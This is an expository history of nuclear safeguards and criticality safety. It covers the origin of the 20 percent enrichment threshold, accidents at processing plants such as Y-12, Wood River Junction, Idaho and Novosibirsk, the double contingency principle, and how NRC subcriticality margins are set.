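The reasoning had also changed. Some licensees asked for the technical reason for guarding low-enriched uranium at all. The NRC answered that terrorists might be unable to enrich it further but a foreign government could, so someone might steal it on a government's behalf and smuggle it out. On this view, uranium below 20 percent was dangerous only if it was enriched further. Hafstad had thought that uranium in the upper part of that range might be usable without further enrichment, if there was enough of it.

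The line gained international endorsement in 1980, when the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the IAEA, recommended reducing the enrichment of research reactor fuel to 20 percent or less. It described that level as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability". Hafstad's judgement in 1954 had been much more hesitant, and he had attached a limit in kilograms to it. Later documents state the line as fact. The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), a history of American production, states that "All HEU is considered to be weapons-usable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) still uses the 20 percent figure to distinguish strategic uranium.

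### The reasons still classified

Neither the law nor the doctrine explains why the commission exempted material that its own director of reactor development had wanted to cap. Kemp and colleagues say the reason is unclear because the details remain classified. New technical findings might have justified the exemption, but the little evidence that is public suggests otherwise. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973, told Congress that uranium was weapons-usable down to 10 percent.

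Kemp and colleagues suggest some possible explanations. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent was rare and mostly sat in research reactors, each with too little to matter, and regulators did not believe thieves would rob several reactors at once. The commission also took advice on safeguards from a panel of industry representatives who expected plutonium to become the normal reactor fuel. A little 20 percent uranium would have seemed a minor worry compared with large flows of plutonium.

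These are guesses, though the 1979 Federal Register notice gives some support to the one about multiple thefts. In that notice, the NRC exempted small sealed sources containing plutonium, partly because a thief would have to rob many widely separated sites undetected to collect 5 kg. But the notice concerned a different material and came thirteen years after the study, so it does not show that regulators used this argument in 1966.

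### Working out the same line for uranium-233

By the 1990s the 20 percent rule was well enough established for engineers to derive other limits from it. The United States held about two tonnes of uranium-233 and was considering whether to dispose of it or use it as a source of bismuth-213, an isotope then in trials as a cancer treatment. The rules treated all uranium-233 as weapons-usable, however much uranium-238 it was mixed with, so a waste site that accepted even a very dilute mixture would have needed the "guns, gates, and guards" of a weapons storage site.

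The 1980 evaluation used the 12 percent line for uranium-233 without giving a technical basis. Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues (1998) set out to supply one in *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report. They took 20 percent uranium-235 as given and looked for the uranium-233 mixture that matched it, which they could do with ordinary, unclassified criticality-safety methods.

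They made the comparison in two ways. First they calculated the critical mass of a bare metal sphere, which is about 750 kg for both 20 percent uranium-235 and 12 percent uranium-233. Then they held the mass of uranium constant and looked for the uranium-233 concentration that gave the same k-effective as 20 percent uranium-235. Two independent calculations gave about 11.5 percent. They chose 12 percent, which several countries were already using. Rounding up made the limit slightly more lenient.

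For uranium containing both isotopes, the proposed test is

(uranium-233 + 0.6 × uranium-235) / total uranium < 0.12

with all quantities by weight. The factor 0.6 is just 12 divided by 20. A mixture with 5 percent uranium-233 and 10 percent uranium-235 scores 0.11 and passes. With 7 percent uranium-233 it scores 0.13 and fails.

Forsberg and colleagues set other numbers in the proposal by copying the pattern of the existing rules. The IAEA's guarding table has an intermediate band for uranium-235 that starts at 10 percent, half of 20, so they started the uranium-233 band at 6 percent, half of 12. They could not copy the lowest limit, because the uranium-235 rules begin at natural enrichment and uranium-233 has no natural level. Instead they used a physical limit, 0.66 percent, below which an evenly spread mixture cannot go critical in practice.

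### The curve and the choice

The Oak Ridge calculations also show how far physics explains the 20 percent line. The 750 kg critical mass at 20 percent enrichment is nearly sixteen times that of pure uranium-235. Critical mass rises faster as enrichment falls further, and becomes infinite at 5.4 percent, close to the 5 percent that Hafstad quoted in 1954.

Lower enrichment therefore makes a weapon much harder to build. The weapon designers who advised the IAEA judged that devices needing such large masses would be impracticable. But the curve has no step at 20 percent. Forsberg and colleagues write that officials drew the line by "technical and political judgements" because there is no clear one in weapons physics. The only sharp physical boundary is near 5 percent, and a limit there would have ruled out most of the research reactors that the United States wanted to sell.

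The figure of 20 percent was probably chosen partly because it is round, since 18 or 22 percent would also have been reasonable given the reactor data. Dropping the limit on quantity was more serious, though it may not have been a deliberate choice. Convenience may have played a part. An exporter can check the enrichment of a single shipment, but a cap on a country's total holding requires someone to track every delivery from every supplier, along with the used fuel.

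The lack of a cap made little practical difference while uranium enriched to just under 20 percent went only to research reactors, a few kilograms or tens of kilograms at a time. Designers of new power reactors now want hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it. For that reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration was preparing in January 2025 to commission a study of the risk, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

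## Criticality accidents in processing plants, 1953 to 1997

Since the 1950s, plants have relied on limits derived from the critical experiments to protect workers near tanks, because the 20 percent enrichment line does not protect them. Chain reactions have sometimes started anyway.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian work, described 60 criticality accidents. Of these, 38 happened in reactors or laboratories, where staff intended to reach criticality or come close to it, and 22 happened in processing plants, where staff did not intend to do either.

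| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Elsewhere | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1958–1965 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The two accidents elsewhere were at Windscale in Britain in 1970 and at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, where two people died. The first decade of production had no reported accidents, probably because the quantities were small. Output then grew quickly, and by about 1960 each of the two big producers had about one accident a year. After 1965 the rate fell at least tenfold in both countries.

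Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries and one involved plutonium metal. None involved powder, and none happened in storage or transport. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2006), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, points out that liquids lower the critical mass and also leak and flow to places where nobody expects them.

The accidents caused severe but very local harm. Everyone who died had been within about a metre of the vessel. The equipment usually survived, and the most violent mechanical effect was a 1,000-litre tank shifting by about a centimetre.

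The deadliest of the 22 accidents happened in January 1958 at Mayak, a Soviet plant where physicists had set up a vessel to measure critical sizes for the plant's equipment. After one experiment they were supposed to drain the solution into narrow 6-litre bottles. They drained some of it, judged the rest safe, unbolted the vessel and lifted it by hand to pour. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the solution and tilting the vessel changed the liquid's shape, which together made the solution critical. All three people holding the vessel died within a week. A colleague 2.5 metres away survived but later lost her sight.

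### Y-12, 1958: solution in a drum

At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, workers stored highly enriched uranium solution in three vessels, each kept to 5 inches (12.7 cm) across to prevent criticality.

In June 1958 the building had closed for an inventory, and its wings were restarting at different times. In one wing that was still idle, staff had cleaned the three vessels and were filling them with water to test for leaks. Meanwhile, uranium solution from a working wing was leaking through a valve into one of the vessels. The night supervisor twice found solution in a nearby glass pipe, traced it to a second valve and had that valve closed. Accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement about the solution, and there was no record of it in the operating log.

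On the afternoon of 16 June the operators drained the test water into a 55-gallon drum, 55 cm across. The uranium solution ran out ahead of the water. An operator with six years' experience stood by to watch for anything unusual, and nobody knows why he did not notice the yellow solution. After about 15 minutes he saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped back and saw a blue flash. The drum held about 56 litres containing 2.1 kg of uranium-235, more than two and a half times the smallest critical mass.

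The water that followed raised k for about 11 minutes and then lowered it, presumably because the liquid became deeper and more compact before the effect of dilution outweighed this. The solution went subcritical after about 20 minutes. Eight people received doses of between 29 and 461 rem, a unit that weights absorbed radiation by the biological harm it does. A few hundred rem to the whole body can kill, but all eight survived the immediate effects, and McLaughlin and colleagues think the prompt evacuation saved at least one life.

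### Wood River Junction, 1964: the wrong bottle

A private plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, recovered highly enriched uranium from the scrap left by fuel manufacture. Its solvent, trichloroethane, picked up traces of uranium that had to be washed out. Workers first washed the solvent by shaking it in 11-litre bottles 5 inches across. The work was slow, and on 16 July 1964 a supervisor let an operator use a mixing vessel 18 inches (46 cm) across instead, as long as the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium.

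That limit was sound, because a full bottle at 800 parts per million holds only about 10 grams of uranium, and even a dozen bottles in the wide vessel would have been far from critical. But the vessel was safe only while its contents were that dilute, and only a label distinguished one bottle from another. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

On 23 July staff cleaning a blocked evaporator found a plug of uranium crystals. They dissolved it, drained the solution (256 grams of uranium per litre) into bottles identical to those used for the solvent, and labelled them correctly. The next evening an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent, and his supervisor told him there was no need. He went ahead anyway, possibly because he wanted an empty bottle, and picked up a bottle of the concentrated solution. Investigators found its label on the floor near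 the cart he had used.

He carried the bottle to the third floor and poured it into the vessel, where a stirrer was turning 41 litres of sodium carbonate solution. The mixture went critical when the bottle was nearly empty and about 2.8 kg of uranium was in the vessel. The operator received about 10,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) and died 49 hours later.

Ninety minutes after the accident, the plant superintendent and a supervisor went in to drain the vessel. When the superintendent switched off the stirrer, the whirlpool in the liquid flattened out, and the more compact shape set off a second reaction that neither man noticed. Investigators worked out that it had happened from the men's radiation doses, about 60 and 100 rad, which were too high for what they had reported doing.

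### Idaho, 1978: a slow change in the chemistry

The Idaho Chemical Processing Plant recovered uranium from used reactor fuel by passing solvent and water-based solutions through tall columns in opposite directions. The solvent picked up uranium in the first column, and a water solution washed the remaining fission products from the solvent in the second. Staff added aluminium nitrate to the water solution at 0.75 moles per litre to stop it from taking the uranium as well. Below about 0.5 moles per litre, uranium began to move into the water.

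This concentration was the control, and it fell for a month because a leaking valve was adding water to the tank where staff prepared the solution. The leak was too slow to show on the level chart over a day or two, and from 29 September the chart recorder had no paper. The tank's density alarm was not working. The plant drawings showed a second density alarm on the tank that fed the column, but nobody had installed it. The current procedure required a sample before each transfer between the tanks, but workers were using an older version without that requirement.

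| Sample date | Aluminium nitrate, moles per litre |
|---|---|
| 15 September | 0.7 |
| 27 September | 0.47 |
| 18 October, the day after the accident | 0.084 |

The water leaving the second column went back to the first, where the solvent picked up the water's uranium again and carried it back to the second. Uranium therefore built up until the second column held about 10 kg instead of less than 1 kg. On the evening of 17 October an operator who was having trouble controlling that column reduced its pressure, which probably let uranium build up faster. The wide section at its base went critical, and a radiation monitor in the plant's stack raised the alarm.

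Thick shielding protected the staff, and nobody received a significant dose. The operator shut off the flows before leaving but left the column's mixing motion running, and the mixing probably ended the reaction by spreading the uranium out. A long and expensive shutdown of the plant followed.

A 1974 safety analysis had identified the danger of dilute aluminium nitrate but wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow of solution to stop.

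### Novosibirsk, 1997: hidden uranium and swollen tanks

At a fuel factory in Novosibirsk, workers etched fuel rods in chemical baths and pumped the used liquid into two flat tanks, each 3.5 metres high, 2 metres long and nominally 10 cm thick. Limiting the thickness was the main control against criticality. The tanks were more than twice as thick as the 4.4 cm that the American standard allows for a slab surrounded by water, so they were safe only under narrower conditions than the standard assumes. Steel sheets kept other objects 14 cm away so they could not reflect neutrons at close range, and the original approval covered only uranium enriched to 36 percent or less.

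In the 1980s the factory switched to 90 percent enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. The designers calculated that the two tanks would need more than 100 kg of uranium-235 to go critical, at a concentration well above 50 grams per litre. Because the equipment was considered safe because of its shape, nobody measured the uranium in the etching liquid, and the building had no means of doing so. The annual inventory treated the whole building as one unit, so a small loss with each batch did not show up.

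In 1996, staff opened a smaller vessel upstream and found a 5.5 kg solid deposit that had been growing for more than ten years. Despite this warning, nobody searched the flat tanks for similar deposits.

Criticality alarms sounded on 15 May 1997, shortly after a routine transfer. Staff pumped in a solution of boron, a neutron absorber, but the reaction returned that evening and four more times by the following afternoon. It stopped for good after they circulated lithium chloride, a more soluble absorber. The tanks turned out to contain 24.4 kg of uranium, with about 17 kg of uranium-235, much of it in a hard crust near the bottom. The tanks had also swollen, to an average internal thickness of about 11.7 cm around the crust and as much as 13.2 cm at some points.

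Doses were insignificant, with a combined total of no more than 0.4 rem for the 20 people nearest the tanks. The factory stayed shut for about three months.

The tanks still held far less uranium than the designers' figure of 100 kg. But that figure was for solution between flat walls 10 cm apart, and the tanks had bulging walls and contained sludge and crust.

### Why the controls failed

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every accident had several causes, none of which would have been enough alone. Designers drew on the same idea when they adopted a rule that no single failure must be able to cause criticality. McLaughlin and colleagues also found that human error was the dominant cause throughout, and that supervisors, senior managers and regulators bore some of the responsibility each time. At Wood River Junction, for example, no regulator had visited in the 131 days since the plant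 opened.

Communication failed in several cases, twice over the telephone. In January 1963 a supervisor at the Siberian Chemical Combine misread a laboratory result and recorded a tenth of the actual uranium content. The operator later telephoned for the result of a new sample, which would normally have exposed the mistake, but the laboratory read out the figure for another vessel, whose contents happened to be a tenth as concentrated. At Mayak in 1965, a caller asking about batch 1726 received the result for batch 1826. Batch 1726 was 44 percent uranium, not 0.32 percent, and the operator loaded more than seven times the permitted mass.

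A change in procedure could remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. At Mayak in April 1957, the limit was 800 grams of uranium per batch, and the operator kept to it. The rules allowed the next batch if no more than 5 percent of the last was missing, so up to 40 grams could stay behind each time. Regular scrubbing of the vessels had removed such deposits until two months before the accident, when the plant replaced it with an acid rinse. The receiving vessel had collected 3.06 kg of uranium-235 when it went critical, and the operator died.

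Wide vessels made these mistakes dangerous. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all the process vessels in Soviet plants had unsafe shapes, because wide vessels maximised production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. This is probably a large part of why accidents became rarer, but specialist staff and written standards arrived in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate. Narrow vessels could also make staff complacent, as they did at Novosibirsk.

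McLaughlin and colleagues conclude in their review that equipment failure was at most a minor factor in every accident. This seems too strong, because valves leaked at Y-12 and Idaho and tanks swelled at Novosibirsk. People should have caught all three problems, but they were still equipment faults.

The Windscale accident shows how hard it can be to foresee such a sequence. Each batch of plutonium solution that passed through a transfer vessel was too dilute to go critical. But a deep U-bend, fitted to stop contamination flowing back, had trapped 39 litres of solvent in the vessel. The solvent took a little plutonium from each batch, possibly for as long as two years, until it held 2.15 kg. Even after investigators knew which vessel was involved, they struggled to explain what had happened. McLaughlin and colleagues take this as evidence that it is impracticable to calculate the probability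 of such an accident for a particular process.

### Comparing the accidents with the measured limits

If the published critical values were badly wrong, some accidents should have happened under conditions that the measurements indicated were safe. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) compares the 21 accidents before Tokaimura with those values. The accident descriptions lacked enough information for detailed computer modelling, but simple hand calculations supported the reported conditions.

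The 2000 review includes a version of this work that adds Tokaimura but leaves out Novosibirsk, where too little was known about the contents of the tanks. For each accident, the reviewers estimated the mass of fissile material and the volume it occupied. They then converted the mass to that of an equivalent sphere:

equivalent spherical mass = actual mass / shape factor

The liquid in the Y-12 drum was 0.42 times as deep as it was wide, and a cylinder of that shape needs about 1.4 times as much material as a sphere to become critical. Dividing the drum's 2.10 kg by 1.4 gives an equivalent mass of 1.50 kg for a sphere. The reviewers compared this mass with the measured curves for spheres at the same concentration, 37.5 grams per litre.

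Shape explains much of the variation in mass between accidents. At Idaho in 1959, 30.9 kg of uranium-235 went critical in a wide, shallow layer in a large waste tank. The layer's shape factor was 25, so the equivalent sphere held 1.24 kg. Across the uranium accidents, actual masses ranged from 1.7 to 30.9 kg, but the equivalent spheres ranged only from 0.9 to 5.2 kg. The two largest equivalents came from a very concentrated solution and a very dilute one, as expected from the measured curves.

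The reviewers judged that 18 of the 21 accidents agreed credibly with the known conditions for criticality. In the other three, the reported mass looked too small for criticality. Two of these, at Mayak in 1953 and 1960, would fit if the calculation allowed for neutrons reflected by nearby objects. For the third, at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1961, the reported mass depends on a concentration measurement with an uncertainty of 30 to 40 percent. In several other accidents, the reported mass was larger than criticality required. The American and Russian accidents showed no systematic difference.

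This check is rough because it ignores vessel walls and nearby reflectors and treats uneven sludge as a uniform mixture. It could not reveal an error of a few percent in a subcritical limit, but it would probably reveal a large one. A more precise check comes from the 1953 Mayak accident, where investigators used experiments and calculations to estimate that the critical amount in the vessel involved was 825 grams of plutonium in 30 litres. Their best estimate of the actual contents was 848 grams, give or take 45, in 31 litres.

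The standard's mass limits for solutions are 0.76 kg of uranium-235 and 0.48 kg of plutonium-239. The smallest reconstructed masses in any of the accidents were well above these limits, at 1.68 kg of uranium-235 and 0.81 kg of plutonium-239.

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the 22 accidents to a criticality analyst's faulty calculation. They are criticality specialists judging their own field, and they admit that drawing lessons from these reports was subjective, but the masses of fissile material involved support their conclusion. The limits were correct for the systems they described, and the accidents happened because the plants no longer matched those systems. Some of the analysts' work was also partly to blame, because it was wrong about what the plant would contain. The 1974 analysis at Idaho was wrong about which combination of faults could cause an accident, and the approval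 at Novosibirsk covered an enrichment the factory had stopped using. Critical experiments could not have corrected either error.

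## The double contingency principle and the margin on k-effective

A correct limit stops protecting people when the plant departs from the conditions the limit assumes, as happened in the processing accidents. Designers therefore add two further allowances. The double contingency principle rules out designs in which a single failure could cause a criticality accident. The margin on k-effective keeps the highest permitted k below 1 to allow for errors in calculation.

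### Unlikely, independent and concurrent

The principle goes back to the first American criticality standard, published in 1964. The present version, in ANSI/ANS-8.1, recommends designs in which an accident would require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". Water leaking into a dry box is one such change, and an oversized batch is another. The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle*, a draft guide for reviewing licence applications, explains what the agency's staff expected of each word.

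An unlikely change is one that a plant should expect rarely or never in its lifetime. If it did happen, the staff would generally take it as evidence of a design fault. The judgement should rest on things a reviewer can check, such as whether the surroundings will corrode a valve, and not on opinion alone. Mistakes in records of chemical analysis usually don't qualify as unlikely. Hugh Paxton wrote in a 1972 report, which Schlesser reprints, that such a mistake is hardly ever a remote possibility because decimal points slip so often. The January 1963 accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine began with a tenfold error of this kind.

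Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, and no single credible event could cause both. Two steps carried out by the same person or with the same equipment are usually not independent.

"Concurrent" is the most misleading of the three words, because the two changes can begin at different times. The first only has to persist until the second occurs, so the risk depends heavily on how long staff take to notice a failure. Suppose each of two controls fails on average once in 20 years and staff repair every failure within a day. Both controls will then be down together about once in 73,000 years. If failures go unnoticed for a year, that becomes roughly once in 200 years. At Idaho in 1978, the solution had been growing more dilute for a month before the column went critical.

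A shared cause can raise the chance of both controls failing together as much as slow repair does. If the first control fails about once in 20 years, and one in a hundred of those failures comes from something that also disables the second, that cause alone makes both fail together about once in 2,000 years. Quick repair does not lower that rate.

For this reason the NRC staff preferred controls on two different parameters, such as mass and moderation, to two controls on the same one. In one example, a plant pumps solution from narrow vessels into a wide tank and relies on the solution being dilute. Two operators each draw a sample, but a single fault can defeat both checks. If the solution has separated into layers, both samples may come from the weak layer. If the laboratory instrument is out of adjustment, both results will be wrong in the same direction. The staff rejected this arrangement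 but accepted a version in which the laboratory analyses the two samples by different methods, the supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector on the pipe shuts a valve if the concentration is too high.

### A glovebox with two controls

One of the draft guide's acceptable examples is a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall) for fissile powder, with one control on moderation and one on mass. The box controls moderation by keeping water out. It is airtight, contains dry nitrogen and has sloping ventilation ducts. The operator controls mass by keeping to a batch limit, and logs each transfer in a computer that sounds an alarm if the total goes too high.

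The guide gives no quantities, but the published limits for uranium-235 can supply some. Suppose the powder is low-density, highly enriched uranium oxide and the batch limit is 0.35 kg of uranium-235.

| Amount in the box | Powder stays dry | Water gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, 0.35 kg | Subcritical | Subcritical, under half the 0.76 kg limit |
| Three batches, 1.05 kg | Subcritical, far below the 88 kg limit for dry oxide | Could go critical, since about 0.81 kg can be enough |

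Either failure alone leaves the box subcritical, so an accident requires both. If the batch limit were raised to 10 kg, the dry powder would still be far below 88 kg, but a single leak could cause an accident. The plant would no longer meet the double contingency principle, even though it would still have two controls, the airtight box and the batch limit.

Even with the smaller batch, someone has to check that the failures are independent. A mislabelled can of wet scrap, for example, could add too much uranium and too much water at once.

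The NRC staff made the same point about counting controls. A thick steel vessel of safe shape, in a place where nothing could corrode it or make it bulge, might satisfy the principle with one control, because no credible change leads to an accident. A process with many routes to criticality may need far more than two. The staff also listed controls too weak to count, including an operator judging concentration by a change of colour and a check that a tank is "essentially empty". They also rejected a mass limit that relied on a pump breaking down before too much uranium collected in its oil, because nobody had seen such a pump fail in that way.

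### Validating a computer code

The glovebox matches published limits, but many arrangements of equipment don't, and analysts then have to calculate k with a computer code. The code simplifies the geometry and the physics, and it relies on measured nuclear data that contain errors. Analysts validate the code by running it on critical experiments, where the true k is known to be 1, to see how large its errors are.

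The average difference between the calculated and true values is the bias:

bias = calculated k − true k

If a code calculates an average k-effective of 0.994 for a set of critical experiments, its bias is −0.006. A tank for which the same code calculates 0.994 may therefore be critical.

The experiments have to resemble the plant, and some resemblances matter more than others. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006) puts most weight on the ratio of moderator to fuel, the mix of isotopes and the speeds of the neutrons. Overall shape usually matters less. A program called TSUNAMI can score the likeness between an experiment and a plant calculation, and the NRC staff tentatively took a score of 0.95 or more as a very high degree of similarity. (This 0.95 is a correlation and has nothing to do with the limit on k.)

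A large collection of experiments can still mislead. If uranium solutions and dry powders have different biases, pooling them may produce an average that fits neither. The staff were also wary of analysts who discarded more than 1 or 2 percent of their experiments as outliers, especially experiments with low calculated values of k-effective, which may reveal a fault in the code. For some types of system with uranium enriched above 5 percent, few suitable experiments exist, and the NRC has looked to larger margins to compensate.

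### Building the upper subcritical limit

The upper subcritical limit is the highest calculated k that a plant may accept. Analysts start from 1, correct it for the bias, and subtract an allowance for uncertainty in the bias. They then subtract an administrative margin, which covers errors that nobody has identified or managed to quantify:

upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin

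An example with invented numbers:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| True critical value | | 1.000 |
| Bias (the code reads low) | −0.006 | 0.994 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.008 | 0.986 |
| Administrative margin | −0.050 | 0.936 |

Suppose the code calculates a k of 0.925 for a proposed tank in its worst credible condition, with 0.004 to add for statistical error and manufacturing tolerances. The total of 0.929 is below the limit of 0.936, so the tank passes. A second tank has a calculated k of 0.938, or 0.942 with the same addition, and fails because it is above 0.936, even though it is below 0.95.

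The margin of subcriticality is the gap between a tank's actual k and the value at which analysts expect it to be critical. Here that value is 0.986 rather than 1, to allow for the bias and its uncertainty. A tank at the limit therefore has a margin of at least 0.050, and more if the model overstates its k. If the plant's conditions fall outside the range of the experiments, the analyst subtracts a further amount for the extrapolation, as in a formula the NRC quoted when reviewing one company's validation.

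In that validation the code gave a k-effective of 1.0017 for the critical experiments, which is slightly too high. The NRC staff's 2006 draft does not allow an analyst to add the 0.0017 to the limit, because taking credit for a positive bias means relying on an error without clearly understanding it.

### Where 0.95 comes from

The limit of 0.95 is 1 minus an administrative margin of 0.05, when the bias and its uncertainty are too small to matter. The NRC draft does not derive the 0.05 from an experiment or calculation. The staff wrote that reviewers had generally accepted it for typical low-enriched plants without a detailed technical justification. The limit is therefore a convention, but a reasonable one, because the margin is larger than the errors of 1 or 2 percent that users of these codes had encountered.

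A k-effective of 0.95 is unreliable as a general measure of safety because the same gap in k can correspond to different masses. By the rule of thumb for highly enriched uranium, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 15 percent of the mass. Schlesser's manual gives a similar rule for larger changes in compact shapes, which is that doubling the mass raises k by about a quarter, for instance from 0.8 to 1.

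These rules do not hold for other shapes and materials. A sphere of uranium solution at the standard's mass limit of 0.76 kg has a k of about 0.98, and roughly another 50 grams would make it critical. A long pipe at the standard's diameter limit of 13.7 cm can also reach about 0.98, but adding mass by lengthening the pipe will never make it critical. A rule that k must never exceed 0.95 would forbid both, although the pipe is far harder to make critical.

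Tom McLaughlin, the Los Alamos specialist who led the 2000 accident review, gave a starker example in a 1995 talk that Schlesser reprints. Universities teach with tanks of natural uranium rods in ordinary water. Their k-effective can exceed 0.98, but experiments have shown that no number of these rods can go critical in ordinary water. McLaughlin argued that limiting the tanks to a k-effective of 0.95 would hamper teaching for no real gain in safety, and that plants with similar material would commit violations that endangered nobody.

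A low k can be equally misleading, by making a system seem safer than it is. A vessel of dry uranium oxide powder may be far below critical, yet adding water alone could make it critical. The NRC staff therefore distinguished the margin in k from what they called the margin of safety, which is how far a physical quantity, such as mass or water content, is from its critical value.

The US Department of Energy gave its reviewers a different rule of thumb, suggesting that a controlled quantity should stay within 90 percent of its critical value even after one contingency has occurred (DOE 1999). It noted that such limits do not correspond to 0.95 or any other particular k. For highly enriched uranium in solution, 90 percent of the critical mass corresponds to a k of about 0.97.

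### Three requirements in American law

The NRC's rules for plants that handle enriched uranium or plutonium are in Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Three of them bear directly on preventing criticality:

| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 70.64(a)(9) | Designs for new facilities and processes must follow the double contingency principle |
| 70.61(b) | Accidents with high consequences must be highly unlikely, or the plant must reduce their consequences |
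| 70.61(d) | Every process must stay subcritical in normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin, and mainly through prevention |

The last two overlap only partly. A criticality accident typically counts as a high-consequence event because a worker could receive more than 100 rem. Under 70.61(b) alone, a company could put the process behind thick shielding, as at Idaho in 1978, and argue that a chain reaction would hurt nobody. The NRC wrote 70.61(d) to rule out that argument because it held that a plant should avoid accidental criticality whatever the dose.

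Companies had asked the NRC not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events, so the agency took them off the explicit list of such events and gave them a separate requirement. According to the NRC draft, the staff had intended a single requirement for criticality, but a literal reading of the final rule leaves both provisions in force. The staff proposed to resolve this by treating 70.61(d) as the stricter one. Preventing a chain reaction also prevents the injuries it would cause, while measures that only prevent injuries may still allow one to occur.

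The draft lets a company leave an event out of the analysis if it is not "credible". An external event can be excluded if a conservative estimate puts it at less than once in a million years. A process failure can be excluded if it would take many unlikely human errors without reason or motive, or if physical laws make it impossible or unquestionably extremely unlikely. The company must analyze every other event, and the process must stay subcritical through each one.

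### The 2006 guidance on smaller margins

Part 70 requires an approved margin but does not give its size. By 2006 the NRC had approved quite different values at different plants, with little guidance on how to choose them. Companies wanted smaller margins because these can let a plant store and process more material. In 2005 the fuel manufacturer Framatome applied to change the administrative margin for finished fuel assemblies at two workstations (*Response to RAI Questions*, 2005).

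The NRC staff also saw that older calculations had a good deal of safety margin hidden in their assumptions. Analysts assumed the worst possible concentration, left out steel that would absorb neutrons, or modeled an inch of water around equipment when there was none. Such assumptions commonly overstated k by several percent. As computers improved, analysts began to model plants more realistically, and this hidden margin shrank. A company that also cut its administrative margin would lose protection from both sources.

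The March 2006 draft treats caution in the modelling and administrative margin as interchangeable, within limits. If a company's model reliably overstates k by 0.03 and its administrative margin is 0.05, the true k is at least 0.08 below critical. A model that reliably overstates k by 0.05, with a margin of 0.03, would give the same gap, provided the company commits to keeping that overstatement for the life of the plant.

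For ordinary low-enriched processes with a sound validation, the NRC draft accepts a margin of 0.05. Smaller margins need more justification, and 0.02 is the minimum even in the best conditions. The staff justified this minimum by noting that nuclear data are generally uncertain by 1 or 2 percent and that programmers had found mistakes in the codes that shifted k by about as much. A mistake in KENO-V.a, a widely used code, had prompted a notice to companies the year before.

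Finished fuel assemblies are the draft's clearest case for a smaller margin. Their dimensions are fixed and closely inspected, many experiments have used almost identical fuel, and reactor experience gives independent evidence of how they behave. A tank of solution has few of these advantages. The draft also permits a smaller margin in abnormal conditions than in normal ones, because abnormal conditions should be rare.

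Plants handling highly enriched uranium have generally had larger margins, because k responds more strongly there to small changes in mass or water. According to the draft, however, the nuclear data for uranium-235 are more accurate than those for uranium-238, so highly enriched systems have smaller errors in their data. The staff left the right margin for such plants to case-by-case review.

The NRC staff rejected outright one argument that the administrative margin was large enough. Some companies had calculated the upper subcritical limit by two statistical methods, only one of which explicitly included the margin. They argued that the margin was sufficient if that method gave the lower limit. But the margin exists to cover errors outside the statistics, such as an undiscovered programming mistake, and both methods could miss those. The NRC issued its final guidance, *Justification for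 Minimum Margin of Subcriticality for Safety*, in June 2006.

### Recommendation or requirement

ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the double contingency principle ("should") but requires that a process be kept subcritical in all credible conditions ("shall"). McLaughlin thought people had forgotten the difference. In a 1995 paper, also in Schlesser, he argued that the principle had always been a guide, subordinate to the duty to prevent any credible accident. Paxton, who sat on the committee that wrote the 1964 standard, had called the principle a "rather subjective rule" that could not replace expert judgement.

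They worried that an analyst could satisfy a requirement by finding two contingencies and might then stop, even if the two were related or there was a third route to criticality that nobody had listed. McLaughlin warned against "simply counting contingencies and stopping at two". The Windscale accident supports him, since nobody had recognised the trap for solvent and it would not have appeared on anyone's list of contingencies.

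The case for a requirement is that "credible" also depends on an analyst's judgement. A plant that must survive any single failure has some protection against one that the analyst wrongly thought improbable. A regulator can also check a design for double contingency before construction, when changing the shape of a tank is still cheap.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The NRC made the principle compulsory for new designs, and the operators of many older plants committed to it in their licences. But the definition in the rules kept the word "should", and the NRC staff read this as allowing exceptions where a company can show convincingly that strict adherence is impracticable. They expected such cases to be extremely rare. They also warned that some operators had claimed double contingency based on weak administrative controls, which might not be enough to satisfy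 70.61. McLaughlin would presumably have agreed with that warning.

### Whether probabilities should replace it

The other dispute is about whether plants should calculate the chance of an accident instead of requiring that it take two unlikely failures to cause one. Calculation is attractive because plants can't determine from the words "unlikely" and "concurrent" how rare an accident has to be. With the invented failure rates, the same two controls can fail together once in 200 years or once in 73,000, depending on how fast staff find a fault. The NRC staff argued that the likelihood of an accident is never zero, so a regulator who demands prevention has to accept some likelihood above zero, whether or not anyone writes it down.

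Companies objected to attaching numbers to double contingency when the NRC was revising Part 70. Criticality specialists also had a technical objection. Paxton held that experience and common sense are usually the only basis for calling a mishap likely or unlikely, and the 2000 accident review concluded that calculating the probability of a particular process accident was impracticable. Pumps and valves fail often enough to give useful statistics, but a plant that has never had an accident lacks useful statistics on how often an operator will pick up the wrong bottle of solution.

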